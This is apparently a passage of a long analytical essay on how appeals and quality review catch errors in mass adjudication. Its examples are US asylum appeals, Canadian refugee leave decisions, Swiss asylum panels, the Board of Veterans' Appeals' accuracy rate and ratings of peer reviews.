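The surge in appeals also gave judges in the Second and Ninth Circuits a lot of practice in asylum law. In *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, Stobb and Kennedy (2023) studied the effect of this practice using more than 4,000 federal appeals decisions from 2002 to 2017. They measured a judge's experience by how many asylum appeals from the Board the judge had heard. Earlier research had measured it by years on the bench and found no effect.

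Judges with more asylum experience deferred less to the Board, and their decisions followed their own policy preferences more closely. Stobb and Kennedy reason that a newcomer has to rely on the agency's account of a complicated case, while an experienced judge knows where to look for weaknesses. Experience should therefore make liberal judges, who tend to sympathise with asylum seekers, more willing to send refusals back, but it may make less liberal judges more confident in upholding them.

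This finding is compatible with Huang's, because he measured the effect on civil cases when immigration cases took up judges' time, and Stobb and Kennedy measured what happened to asylum cases as judges got used to them. Still, it complicates the idea that less deference means better review. An experienced judge may well catch more of the Board's errors, but if two experienced judges look harder at the same refusal and disagree because of their politics, at least one of them is wrong, and the result depends even more on who hears the case.

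It also complicates proposals for a specialised immigration appeals court, which scholars and policymakers have considered to relieve the other courts. Such a court would probably scrutinise the Board more closely, and it would spare civil litigants the side effects that Huang found. But its decisions might depend heavily on who appointed its judges.

### Choosing which decisions to review

By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the Board had 202,946 appeals waiting, up from 37,285 ten years earlier. In February 2026, the Executive Office for Immigration Review announced that the Board would stop deciding most new appeals. Under its interim rule, a Board member would dismiss an appeal within 15 days of its arrival unless a majority of the permanent members voted to hear it. Most people would have 10 days to appeal instead of 30, and could no longer raise any issue they left out of their first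 notice.

The Office argued that immigrants were waiting years for the Board to agree with the immigration judge. It reported that the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 0.2%, between October 2023 and mid-September 2025. If those were the only reversals, review could add almost no accuracy.

Fourteen former members of the Board disputed the figure in *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026). In the Board's public reading room, they found more than 450 sustained appeals covering a shorter period, and they suspected that the Office had counted only cases with a particular computer code. Even 450 would be less than 1% of the total. More importantly, they objected that the count left out remands.

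The former members give the example of an immigration judge who finds that someone would probably face persecution at home but refuses asylum because the application was late. If the Board decides that the application was on time, it usually has to send the case back for the judge to decide whether to grant asylum. The immigrant has won the appeal, but the Board's records show a remand. The former members say that the Office omitted thousands of remands for error, perhaps tens of thousands, but they don't give a count. If there were 5,000, the Board would have found a significant mistake in another 9% of appeals.

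The former members had an obvious interest in defending their old work, but they explained why the Board might catch things that immigration judges miss. Immigration judges spend nearly 40 hours a week on the bench and usually announce a decision as soon as the hearing ends. Board members had staff lawyers, time for research and written arguments from both sides. Under the new rule, most immigrants would have had to make their whole case in the first notice, before seeing a transcript of the hearing.

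The Office did not expect significantly more people to go to federal court, although it accepted that faster decisions might mean more cases each year. It reasoned partly that immigrants who would have won before the Board could not have gone to court anyway. But if the Board dismissed their appeals, they would lose and could then go to court. In 2002, according to Huang, nobody at the agency seems to have foreseen the surge in court cases either.

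On 8 March 2026, Judge Randolph Moss of the federal district court in Washington struck down the new dismissal procedure, the 10-day deadline and the rule on omitted issues, a day before they were due to take effect. He did so because the Office had not let the public comment first, which the law requires for such changes. He left some smaller changes in place, including a requirement that both sides file their written arguments at the same time. Five days later, the Office confirmed to immigration judges that the deadline was still 30 days, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*. The provisions he struck down were still not in effect in June, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026). His decision concerned how the Office had made the rule, so it did not settle whether reviewing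 every appeal is worthwhile.

The board couldn't review everything, so the Office wanted members to pick appeals that raised new or complex legal questions. That could be a good way to develop the law, but routine cases can also contain serious mistakes. A clerk may mix up two dates, or a judge may overlook a document.

Fees are another way to select appeals, since people may be less willing to pay for a hopeless one. Congress raised the fee for an appeal to the Board to $900 in 2025. The Office says the increase has not noticeably reduced the number of appeals and that people can still request a waiver. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026) argues that poor immigrants already struggle to raise the money within 30 days. If the fee screens out people because they can't afford it, it does little to help find errors.

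Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose using a statistical model to choose cases for review. The model would learn from a court's past decisions and estimate what share of the court's judges would have decided each new case differently. People would then review the decisions with the most predicted disagreement. The proposal covers legal decisions in general, but it fits immigration courts well. If a Miami judge refused a Colombian applicant whom most colleagues would probably have accepted, the model could flag the refusal even if the applicant had no lawyer and never appealed.

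Laqueur and Copus argue that because reviewers would still make the decision, their proposal avoids the main objections to using algorithms in law, such as that a formula can't give a defendant an explanation. A wrong prediction would waste some of a reviewer's time or leave a decision unreviewed, as most are now.

But the model treats the decision most judges would make as the correct one, so if most of them wrongly refused a certain kind of claim, it would flag the few who accepted it. It could also fail to help the people in Hausman's study. A model given only someone's nationality and the date their case began might correctly predict that most judges would have let them stay. A reviewer might then open the file, find no asylum application and no evidence, and conclude that the order was correct. To help these people, the model would have to flag a judge's refusal to postpone a hearing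 as well as the final order.

### How far federal courts must defer

Four days before Moss's ruling, the Supreme Court narrowed review at the next level up, in the federal appeals courts. *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* concerned how those courts should review a finding that the harm an asylum seeker suffered was not serious enough to count as persecution. Six circuits had been deciding afresh whether the harm was persecution, and five had been deferring to the finding, according to Valdez (2026) in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*.

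The justices unanimously chose deference, so a court can now overturn such a finding only if "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The law firm Quarles' *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations* explains that this applies even when nobody disputes the facts and the only question is whether they amount to persecution. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the ruling as a forerunner of three later decisions that term, which gave the government more freedom in enforcing immigration law.

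In the six circuits that used to decide the question afresh, judges should now correct fewer errors but also overturn fewer sound decisions. The net effect on accuracy is unknown. The ruling should make the formal rule the same everywhere, but practice may still vary. Huang found that workload can change how often judges reverse under the same rule, and Stobb and Kennedy found that experience affected judges most on issues where the law requires them to defer to the agency's expertise.

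The new standard is poorly suited to narrowing the gap between the two Miami judges. A federal court can overturn a refusal only if it finds that no reasonable judge could have reached it. If one judge could reasonably accept a claim and another could reasonably refuse it, a refusal stands, and the outcome depends on which judge the clerk happened to pick.

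## Refugee appeals in Canada and Switzerland: estimating error without an answer key

Canada's Federal Court also assigns refugee cases to judges roughly at random, but its claimants must persuade two judges in turn. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the second judge's decisions to assess the first judge's, even though nobody ever learns which cases deserved to succeed.

### One judge to open the door, another to hear the case

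Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board makes the first decision on a refugee claim, and accepts about half. About 65% of the people it refuses apply to the Federal Court. At the leave stage, one judge reads the file and the lawyers' written arguments and decides, without giving reasons, whether the claimant has an "arguable case". Claimants who fail here usually face deportation. For the others, a judge, usually a different one, holds a hearing at which the lawyers argue but rarely bring new evidence. A claimant who wins normally gets a new decision from another member of the Board.

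Both judges review whether the Board's decision was reasonable and its procedure fair, not whether the claimant is a refugee. In cases filed from 1995 to 2012, leave judges allowed 14% to go to a hearing, and hearing judges ruled for the claimant in 44% of those, so about 6% of applicants won. Sah and Stiglitz would call this a hierarchy, because either judge can end a case by refusing it.

Rehaag (2013), in *Thursday Thinkpiece*, studied more than 23,000 cases from 2005 to 2010. Four judges granted leave in fewer than 5% of their cases, and one granted it in 70%. Rehaag concluded that outcomes too often depend on who decides, and that inconsistency at the leave stage affects far more people than inconsistency at the hearing.

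### Using the second judge to grade the first

Approval rates show that judges differ in severity, but not whether equally severe judges would approve the same people. Two judges who each approve 20 of the same 100 cases might choose the same 20 or 20 entirely different ones, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 cases. When only one judge sees each case, as in American immigration courts, researchers can do little more than narrow this range, which is what *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) does.

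In Norris's model, every case has a strength, which a judge perceives with some error. The judge passes the case if its perceived strength is above a personal threshold. A high threshold makes a judge severe, and a wide spread of errors makes a judge inconsistent. A judge who passes the strongest 20 cases and one who passes 20 at random have the same approval rate, but the cases they pass should fare differently before another judge.

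Suppose Judge A and Judge B each pass 20 cases out of 100, and the same hearing judge then rules for the claimant in 12 of A's cases and 7 of B's. Leave judges take turns on duty and receive whatever files have piled up, so over time A and B should see a similar mix. If they judged every case's strength perfectly, they would pass equally strong cases, which would succeed equally often at the hearing. The gap suggests that A is better at finding cases that a colleague will accept. If both had read the same 100 files, each would have passed at least five cases that the other rejected, so they would have disagreed on at least ten.

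This comparison remains valid even if the hearing judge makes many mistakes, as long as stronger cases are more likely to succeed. Random mistakes shrink the gap between A and B but don't reverse it.

Norris grades hearing judges by how their decisions change with the quality of the cases they receive. The leave judge who passed 70% sent on many weak cases, while stricter colleagues sent on stronger ones. A consistent hearing judge should accept a noticeably larger share of the stronger group, whereas one who tossed a coin would accept half of each. To compare leave judges with different approval rates, Norris also uses the timing of decisions, such as hearings at noon, because timing affects how readily judges say yes. The main results are similar without the timing data.

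### What the method takes for granted

Both judges have to be looking for roughly the same thing, which seems reasonable here because an arguable case is one that might succeed at the hearing. The hearing judge also can't simply defer to the leave judge. The leave judge's name is not immediately visible, and judges told Norris that they rarely look it up. Norris found no sign that particular pairs of judges agreed unusually often, as they might if some trusted each other or shared a legal outlook.

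Norris also assumes that, for a case of a given strength, one judge's error is unrelated to another's, and has to choose mathematical shapes for the errors (a bell curve) and for case strength (many weak cases and a thin tail of strong ones). These choices matter because two leave judges never decide the same application.

The biggest limitation is that a claim's "strength" is, in effect, the average view of the court's judges. If most of them misread a certain kind of claim, the model treats those claims as weak, and a judge who reads them correctly looks inconsistent. Norris therefore measures noise around the court's consensus and cannot detect errors that all the judges share. A proficiency test that accepts the most common answer as correct has the same limitation.

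### How often equally severe judges disagree

Norris matched leave judges whose approval rates were within one percentage point of each other.

| | If judges' errors are unrelated | Smallest figure possible under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the two disagree | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| One judge's approvals that the other would refuse | 57.6% | 15.2% |

The 13.2% disagreement rate looks modest only because judges refuse most cases. Two judges who each approved 14% of cases at random would disagree on about 24%. *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, a doctoral dissertation (Norris, 2018), contains the same analysis with the main estimates unchanged, and describes the judges as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins.

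Differences in severity explain less than half of the disagreement between judges. Two judges picked at random would disagree on about 23% of cases, but only 8% if all judges were perfectly consistent and differed only in their thresholds. Norris thinks most of the remaining disagreement comes from misjudging individual cases, because lasting differences in outlook should have made some pairs of judges agree more than others. That test would miss an outlook held by only one judge, but Norris argues that refugee files are too simple for every judge to have a different outlook.

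A survey of refugee lawyers offers some outside support for the estimates. Norris says the lawyers' ratings of judges are highly correlated with the estimates, but the relationship looks weak for consistency. A judge rated one standard deviation more consistent by a lawyer had an estimated error spread only about a tenth of a standard deviation smaller. Lawyers appear before judges only at hearings, so they may know little about how judges handle the leave stage.

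### Would one in five win at a hearing?

Norris estimates that if every applicant got a hearing, 19.4% would win instead of 6%, or about 7,700 more families over the period studied. This estimate can be checked against the record of the very lenient leave judge. After adjustment for where and when the cases arose, that judge let 67% of applicants through to a hearing, and 27% of those won. So at least 18% of a typical batch could win at a hearing, even if everyone the judge refused would have lost.

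The 19.4% in Norris's model estimates how many applicants would win at a hearing, which may differ from how many should win. It therefore doesn't show that leave judges wrongly turn away 13 people in every 100. In the model, even if the judges had passed exactly the strongest 14% of cases, only a little over 8% of applicants would have won. Most of the extra winners would come from the many weaker cases, each with a small chance. The median claimant has a 6% chance of getting a hearing and would have a 12% chance of winning one. A hearing may bring out something important in one such case in eight, or hearing judges may accept one weak case in eight by mistake. The model can't separate new information from error at the second stage.

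Hearing every case would also mean seven times as many hearings, and Norris warns that judges might then decide differently. Rehaag has proposed smaller changes, according to YFile, York University's news site. A leave judge could ask whether any colleague might find the case arguable, which should let more people through. Or one judge could handle both stages, so that a claimant would need to draw a favourable judge only once.

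Under the second proposal, a judge who errs at the first stage may repeat the error at the second. The same judge already handles both stages occasionally, by chance, and Norris found a correlation of 0.32 between that judge's errors at the two stages. Some of this may reflect a lasting preference for certain kinds of argument, and some may come from misreading the same facts twice. Either way, a claimant with a good case would no longer lose because a second judge misread it, but a weak case that the judge had overrated would get a less independent check.

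These estimates describe the system before December 2012, when a new appeal division within the Board took over part of the court's work. The division's members also differ widely in how often they grant appeals. In 2017, one member granted 8% and another 61%, according to Rehaag's testimony on openparliament.ca.

### Experience and workload

Judges became much more consistent with practice. Norris estimates how often one judge would refuse a case that an equally severe colleague had passed, if all the judges had the same experience:

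| Experience on the court | Approvals a colleague would refuse |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | 74% |
| After one year | 54% |
| After five years | 45% |
| After ten years | 30% |

New judges may be learning to recognise good cases, or they may be learning what their colleagues accept. Judges give no reasons for leave decisions, so a newcomer has no written examples to study. Stobb and Kennedy found that experience made American judges follow their own policy preferences more closely in asylum cases, but Norris found no significant difference in consistency between judges appointed by Canada's two main parties.

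A 10% heavier load of leave cases made judges about 2% less consistent. The effect came from judges with less than five years on the court, although the difference between them and their senior colleagues could be due to chance. Huang's American reversal rates left open whether busier judges choose less reliably or merely become more cautious. Norris's method separates the two, and the results suggest that inexperienced judges do choose less reliably when they are busy.

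How governments choose judges may matter even more. In 1988 Canada began requiring committees to screen candidates, which made it harder to reward unqualified party supporters with judgeships. Norris estimates that two equally severe judges would disagree on 18.3% of cases if both were appointed before the reform, and on 6.6% if both were appointed after it. The difference is statistically clear only when Norris accounts for the earlier appointees' greater experience.

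### Three Swiss judges and one unsigned decision

When a panel of judges decides a case and the court publishes their votes, researchers can see disagreements directly. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 such cases from courts in Norway, Brazil and the United States. In up to half of the disagreements, the judge who was usually more lenient wanted the tougher outcome, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026). This fits Norris's finding that judges differ in more than severity.

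Judges can disagree even when their published votes match. Fischman (2007), in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, estimates that judges on American three-judge panels disagree substantially more often than they dissent, because dissenting has drawbacks. Many European courts publish no individual votes. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, which hears asylum appeals, issues one decision in the name of the whole panel.

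In September 2007, three Swiss judges upheld the refusal of a man from Guinea who had no identity papers and said he had fled persecution. Six weeks later, the same judges sent a similar case, also brought by a Guinean, back for a new decision. The main visible difference was that a different one of the three judges presided. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, looked for this pattern in 1,739 appeals from that year.

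The chair receives the file first and has a clerk draft a decision. The second judge reads the file and the draft, and the third also sees the second judge's comments. Either can propose changes, and if the three can't agree, they vote. Objecting takes work, so a judge may go along with a draft without checking it closely.

Software assigns the judges and their seats, mainly to balance workloads. After accounting for the appellant's country of origin, Hangartner and colleagues found no sign that certain judges got stronger cases. They could therefore test whether a judge's leanings affected decisions more when that judge chaired the panel than when they held another seat.

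Suppose a lenient judge would grant 30% of appeals and two stricter colleagues would grant 10% each, and all three rank the appeals in the same order. Under majority rule, the panel grants 10%, whoever chairs it. If the chair decides alone, the panel grants 30% when the lenient judge chairs it and 10% otherwise. Suppose panels chaired by the lenient judge actually grant 19%. The chair deciding alone in 45% of cases and the majority deciding in the other 55% would produce that rate.

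Hangartner and colleagues had to estimate each judge's leanings and the decision rule at the same time, using the many combinations in which the judges sat. The outcomes fitted a rule in which the chair always decides about as well as one in which the majority always decides. A mixture of the two fitted clearly better than either, with the chair deciding in an estimated 45% of cases, though the 95% interval is wide (17% to 77%).

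In most of the 45% of cases that the chair controlled, all three judges would have reached the same result anyway. In the invented court, the lenient judge and the majority differ on 20% of appeals, so the chair's extra power changes only 9% of outcomes (45% of that 20%) when that judge presides. The method can't identify which decisions the chair controlled.

### Counting three judges as three opinions

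The chair decided alone in an estimated 66% of cases with senior chairs and 31% with junior ones. There is a 92% chance that the true share is higher for senior chairs. This pattern is consistent with deference to rank, but also with chairs who know the file best persuading their colleagues with good arguments. Because the decisions are unsigned, they don't show which happened.

Either way, a panel whose members lean on one draft gives less protection against error than three separate judgments. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Letting the chair alone settle 45% of cases would lower that to about 85%, removing nearly half the benefit of voting. This estimate is optimistic because the other judges have read the chair's draft before they form a view.

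The panels made decisions somewhat more uniform. Hangartner and colleagues estimate that a different panel would have reached a different result in at least 8.4% of cases, compared with 10.3% if chairs always decided alone. Both figures apply if judges agree on which appeals are stronger and differ only in how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If their rankings had nothing in common beyond the appellant's country of origin, the first figure would be 26.9%. Hangartner and colleagues expect the true figure to be closer to 8.4%, but Sigstad's findings give some reason to doubt that. More uniform decisions also aren't necessarily more accurate, since a court could be perfectly uniform by refusing every appeal.

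Hangartner and colleagues suggest discouraging judges from deferring to the chair when they disagree. A more drastic option is for all three judges to review the appeal at the same time and write separate drafts, ideally without knowing who else is on the panel. This would make the second and third readings close to blinded second reviews. But it would take far more of the judges' time, and without more judges the court could build up a large backlog.

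## The US Board of Veterans' Appeals: a randomized test of quality review

For years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals picked draft decisions at random for an extra check, so researchers could compare drafts that got the check with those that didn't. This was a more direct test than was possible in Canada and Switzerland, where researchers had to infer what each judge contributed from the way courts assigned cases.

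### From the benefits office to the court

A veteran who wants compensation for an injury or illness linked to military service first applies to the benefits office of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). If the office refuses or pays less than the veteran thinks is due, the veteran can appeal to the Board, which is also part of VA. A staff attorney at the Board drafts a decision, and a veterans law judge signs it. The judge can award the benefit, refuse it, or send the case back to the benefits office for more work. Veterans who are still dissatisfied can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of VA.

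In 1998 the Board began having a team of staff attorneys check a random sample of judges' draft decisions for legal errors. When the attorneys found an error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before it went to the veteran. The Board wanted the programme to measure the accuracy of its decisions and to reduce the number of cases that the court sent back.

### What the random draw shows

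*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board randomly selected 5–10% of drafts for review. The researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded the decision, and describe their estimates as precise.

Because the drafts were drawn at random, the reviewed and unreviewed groups were alike on average, in difficulty and in everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the review or from chance. If supervisors had chosen the drafts, they might have picked the hardest cases or the weakest judges, and reviewed decisions could then have done worse in court even if the review had improved them. The random draw also largely removes the effect of the court's own failings from the comparison, since a court that remanded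 far too many decisions would do so in both groups. The selection effect that makes immigration appeals so hard to interpret also applies equally to both groups.

The comparison would miss any benefit that also reaches unreviewed drafts. A judge who gets a memo may avoid the same mistake in later cases, and judges who know that any draft may be picked may take more care over all of them. These effects matter because a check on 5–10% of drafts can't do much for the Board's work as a whole unless it changes how judges handle the rest. But a large general benefit seems unlikely, because in later years the court was still remanding most of the decisions that reached it.

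Appeals and remands are also an imperfect measure of whether decisions were right. If a memo persuaded a judge to withdraw an award that the law didn't allow, the veteran would be more likely to appeal, so correcting the error would count against the review.

### An accuracy rate that rises when reviewers miss errors

Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design. The Board also used the reviewers' findings to calculate its "accuracy rate", the share of drafts in which they found no error. For more than a decade, it told Congress and the public that this rate was between 91% and 95%. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, such performance measures affect the Board's funding. Each error that a reviewer recorded gave the judge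 a chance to fix a decision, but it also made the Board look worse.

An accuracy rate of this kind is the reversal rate turned upside down. If reviewers object to 8% of drafts, the published accuracy is 92%, whatever the drafts are really like. Suppose that reviewers never object to a correct draft:

| Drafts that contain an error | Share of those errors that reviewers record | Published accuracy |
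|---|---|---|
| 8% | All | 92% |
| 16% | Half | 92% |
| 40% | One in five | 92% |

A team that recorded nothing at all would report 100%.

SIEPR reports that the Board counted errors extremely deferentially. When the reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran then appealed, the court remanded it nearly three-quarters of the time. VA's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was remanding so many decisions. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had once run the review office, told SIEPR that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

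The small number of recorded errors also limited how many remands the memos could prevent. Suppose reviewers object to 7% of drafts, and those drafts are no more likely than the rest to end in a remand. Even if judges fixed all of those drafts perfectly, remands among reviewed cases would fall by only 7%, for example from 60 per 1,000 decisions to 56.

The definition of an error had affected the Board's reported accuracy rate before. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the rate was understated because reviewers counted faults in a decision's format that would never lead the court to reverse or remand it. Leaving these out would have raised the 2001 rate from 87% to 92%. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that VA then took steps to correct the calculation. GAO's objection was reasonable, since a misplaced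 heading does a veteran no harm. By the same reasoning, the rate is also distorted when reviewers leave out errors that the court would act on.

Other agencies have checked their work in a similar way. Mashaw's *How Much of What Quality?* describes how reviewers at the Social Security Administration noted only "relatively clear errors" in disability decisions, although federal courts were reversing or remanding nearly half of the denials that claimants appealed. To avoid delaying cases, they also reviewed decisions only after it was too late to correct a mistaken award.

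### Only "undebatable" errors

The Board still reviews a random sample of drafts. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) described the procedure to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. Each month, attorneys in the Board's quality office read about 300 drafts using checklists. Board officials said the attorneys must respect the judges' discretion, so they look only for "undebatable" errors. An attorney who suspects one brings it to a meeting, where a majority of the attorneys and the head of the office must agree before the office sends the judge a memo. The judge may follow the advice, ignore it or ask the office to reconsider. Even if the Board's chief counsel then upholds the objection, the judge makes the final decision.

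This makes false alarms unlikely, but a real error can be missed or rejected at any step. Suppose the first attorney notices 80% of errors, and the majority, the head of the office and the judge each accept 80% of the real errors that reach them. The judge would then correct 41% of the errors in the sample. Nobody knew the real figure in 2023, because the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections.

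The small size of the sample limits how many errors review can correct even more. In the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in cases brought under a new appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board decided 23,529 such cases that year, so about 1,900 of them probably contained an error, even by the Board's own narrow definition. Correcting all 144 drafts would have fixed fewer than 8% of those cases. Most of any benefit again had to come from what judges learned. The Board sent them a monthly digest of errors and held training sessions, but it had not studied whether these reduced mistakes.

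The reviewers and the court also seem to have found different faults. From 2020 to 2022, the most common error the reviewers recorded, at 31% of the total, was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily. Veterans have little reason to take that error to court, because their cases are still open. The court remanded, in whole or in part, about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, and about three-quarters of the reasons were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings. Reviewers who can only record errors that are beyond debate will seldom object to an inadequate explanation.

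One official calculated the accuracy rate alone, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

### The Board's defence

Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, defended its work at the same hearing. The transcript, *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), also contains a detailed reply from Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans.

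Arnold's first argument was that appealed cases are not typical. Veterans appeal fewer than 8% of the Board's roughly 100,000 decisions a year. If they appeal 80 of every 1,000 and the court remands 64 of those, it has found fault with only 6.4% of all decisions, which is compatible with an accuracy rate above 90%. Similarly, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had passed and veterans then appealed, but those were few, so the rate does not mean that most of the passed decisions were flawed.

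But the 92% includes many veterans with little to appeal. About a third of the Board's decisions grant at least some of what the veteran wanted, and by Stolz's figures the Board sends nearly two-fifths back to the benefits office. That leaves fewer than 30% as outright refusals. If only veterans who lost outright appealed, the 8% who appeal would be more than a quarter of that group. The true share is lower, because some appeals come from veterans who won part of their claim. Some veterans who didn't appeal may also have had a good case. Even if the appealed cases are unusual, that can't explain why reviewed decisions did no better than unreviewed ones.

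He also argued that a remand need not mean a wrong outcome. About 78% of appeals go back to the Board without a judge of the court seeing them, because the veteran's and VA's lawyers agree to it. Arnold compared these agreements, which mostly require the Board to explain a refusal more fully, to legal settlements. He described a veteran who had told a Board judge three times that the proposed award would satisfy the appeal. Private lawyers still took the case to court twice, and each time it came back for more explanation, but the award stayed the same. He said the court's judges uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen.

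Stolz replied that this comparison leaves out the cases that judges remand, much as the immigration office's figure of 0.2% did. In the 2022 fiscal year, the court's judges upheld 411 decisions and set aside about 1,120 at least in part, so they upheld about 27%. He also disputed the account of the agreed remands, saying that VA's lawyers sign them because they accept that the Board made some mistake, such as leaving out evidence that favoured the veteran. The law requires the Board to give adequate reasons, and the court is not supposed to send a case back unless the error harmed the veteran.

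Both men had an interest in the answer. Arnold was defending his own organisation, and he pointed out that remands bring veterans' lawyers $45–50 million a year in fees. Still, Stolz is right that a missing explanation can be more than a matter of wording, because a judge who doesn't discuss a doctor's letter may have found it unconvincing or may never have read it.

Knowing what happens after a remand would help to settle this. At the hearing, Representative Scott Franklin said that something changes in 69% of cases. Arnold objected that the analysis behind the figure counted changes up to three years later, when the Board might be looking at a very different case. VA did have figures for cases that the Board itself sends back to the benefits office, where veterans then won 17% of the time under the old appeals procedure and 35–40% under the new one. Some of those wins must have depended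 on new evidence, so the figures don't show how many of the first decisions were wrong on the evidence available.

### Changes since 2023

GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that follows up the testimony, lists the Board's changes as of July 2025. In December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure for calculating the rate, with a second official to certify the result. It also renamed the measure the "quality assurance rate", a more modest description of what the reviewers count.

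Judges who get a memo now have ten days to say whether they will correct the error. The Board uses their answers to calculate a compliance rate, which officials say has been high. Tracking their answers closes one gap in the old procedure, although a high rate is less impressive when memos cover only undebatable errors. The rate is also based on what judges say they have done or will do, so it doesn't measure whether veterans' cases turn out better. Since the Board still selects drafts at random, it could measure that by repeating Ho and colleagues' comparison on newer cases.

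Judges now get monthly reports on their decisions that the court has remanded. The Board also says it sends each remanded case back to the judge who signed the original decision. This should help judges learn from the court, though a judge may be slower than a colleague to see what was wrong with their own decision.

The Board continues to reject GAO's advice to study how consistently its judges decide, which it regards as a threat to their independence. The dispute dates back at least to 2002, when GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* reported that VA was not measuring consistency, even though it acknowledged that equally competent people could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Measuring disagreement wouldn't oblige anyone to change a decision, but it could reveal that a judge misunderstands a rule, which reviewing a handful of randomly chosen drafts might never do.

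Pressure to work faster has since grown. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reports that VA raised the number of cases each Board attorney must complete. In a survey commissioned by the attorneys' union, 97% said the new quotas made errors in Board decisions more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. Action Network's *Veterans Deserve a Thorough Review of Their Appeals*, a campaign page, reports more than 300 respondents. The Board has roughly 1,000 attorneys, and those who resent the quotas were probably more likely to respond. One attorney told NOTUS that, to save time, colleagues send a case back to the benefits office as soon as they find one mistake and leave any other mistakes for somebody else.

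VA answered that its internal measures show accuracy improving. According to its public figures, about 83% of the benefits office's claims have no errors, up from about 79% in 2024. But Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for VA's inspector general, told NOTUS that the benefits office checks claims against a limited list of errors. Her auditors look for any departure from VA policy or federal law and find a higher error rate.

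### The case for an outside court

If an agency has reasons to overlook its own errors, an independent court might be better at catching them. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) defends judicial review for agencies whose judges decide very large numbers of cases. One example is the Board, whose judges decided an average of 687 cases each in 2013, but the argument draws mainly on Social Security and immigration cases.

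Gelbach and Marcus agree with Mashaw, a leading sceptic, that correcting individual errors and setting precedents do not alone justify the courts' involvement. Federal courts see only about 3% of the decisions made by Social Security's judges, so correcting errors directly helps very few claimants. Gelbach and Marcus also doubt that hurried officials follow precedents well enough to make up for this.

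Their case rests on another job for courts, which they call "problem-oriented oversight". A court that hears many appeals from one agency can notice recurring problems, such as a biased immigration judge whom the agency has done nothing about, or an internal instruction that leads Social Security's judges to refuse valid claims. It can then press the agency to fix the cause. They argue that this can improve thousands of decisions, including for people who never appeal, even if the court reviews very few.

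Gelbach and Marcus think courts are well placed to do this because people with grievances bring them the information. Judges are also independent of the agency and of Congress, and can criticise a practice without worrying about the agency's budget or reputation. Gelbach and Marcus suggest that courts gather simple data on the appeals they hear, so that they can tell recurring problems from isolated mistakes. They accept that judges now do this unevenly, and that the costs and benefits are hard to measure.

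Unlike the Board's own reviewers, the veterans' court is independent, because it gains nothing from a high accuracy rate. It has also exposed a recurring problem, inadequate explanation, which has been the main reason for its remands. But a court can only press an agency to change. Board officials told Curda that reducing remands was not their goal and that they had not analysed the causes. They had analysed causes at least once, in 2017, when they studied remands over a special kind of disability rating and then trained judges to handle it differently.

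In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues use the same experiment to argue for combining court decisions, oversight by the people affected and better management inside the agency. They conclude that the Board used its quality programme to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. A U.S. House bill introduced in December 2025, *H.R. 6698*, would require the Board to identify in its annual report the factors behind its delays and remands, which a single percentage could not show.

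## Rating peer reviews: experiments on whether people can judge a review

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, researchers could compare the quality reviewers' findings with later court decisions. Scientific journals have no equivalent of that court and seldom learn whether a referee's advice was right, so editors who want to know how good their referees are rate the referees' reports. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such ratings are.

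### Who rates reviews, and why

Editors use ratings to decide whom to ask again, because a reviewer's credentials are a poor predictor of how well they will review. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most background factors, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings.

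Research funders also rate reviews. Goldberg and colleagues cite a European Science Foundation survey of 30 funders, in which more than 60% routinely rated every review of a grant proposal. Funders use the ratings to discard poor reviews and to decide which reviewers to trust in future. Some conferences also give awards to their highest-rated reviewers.

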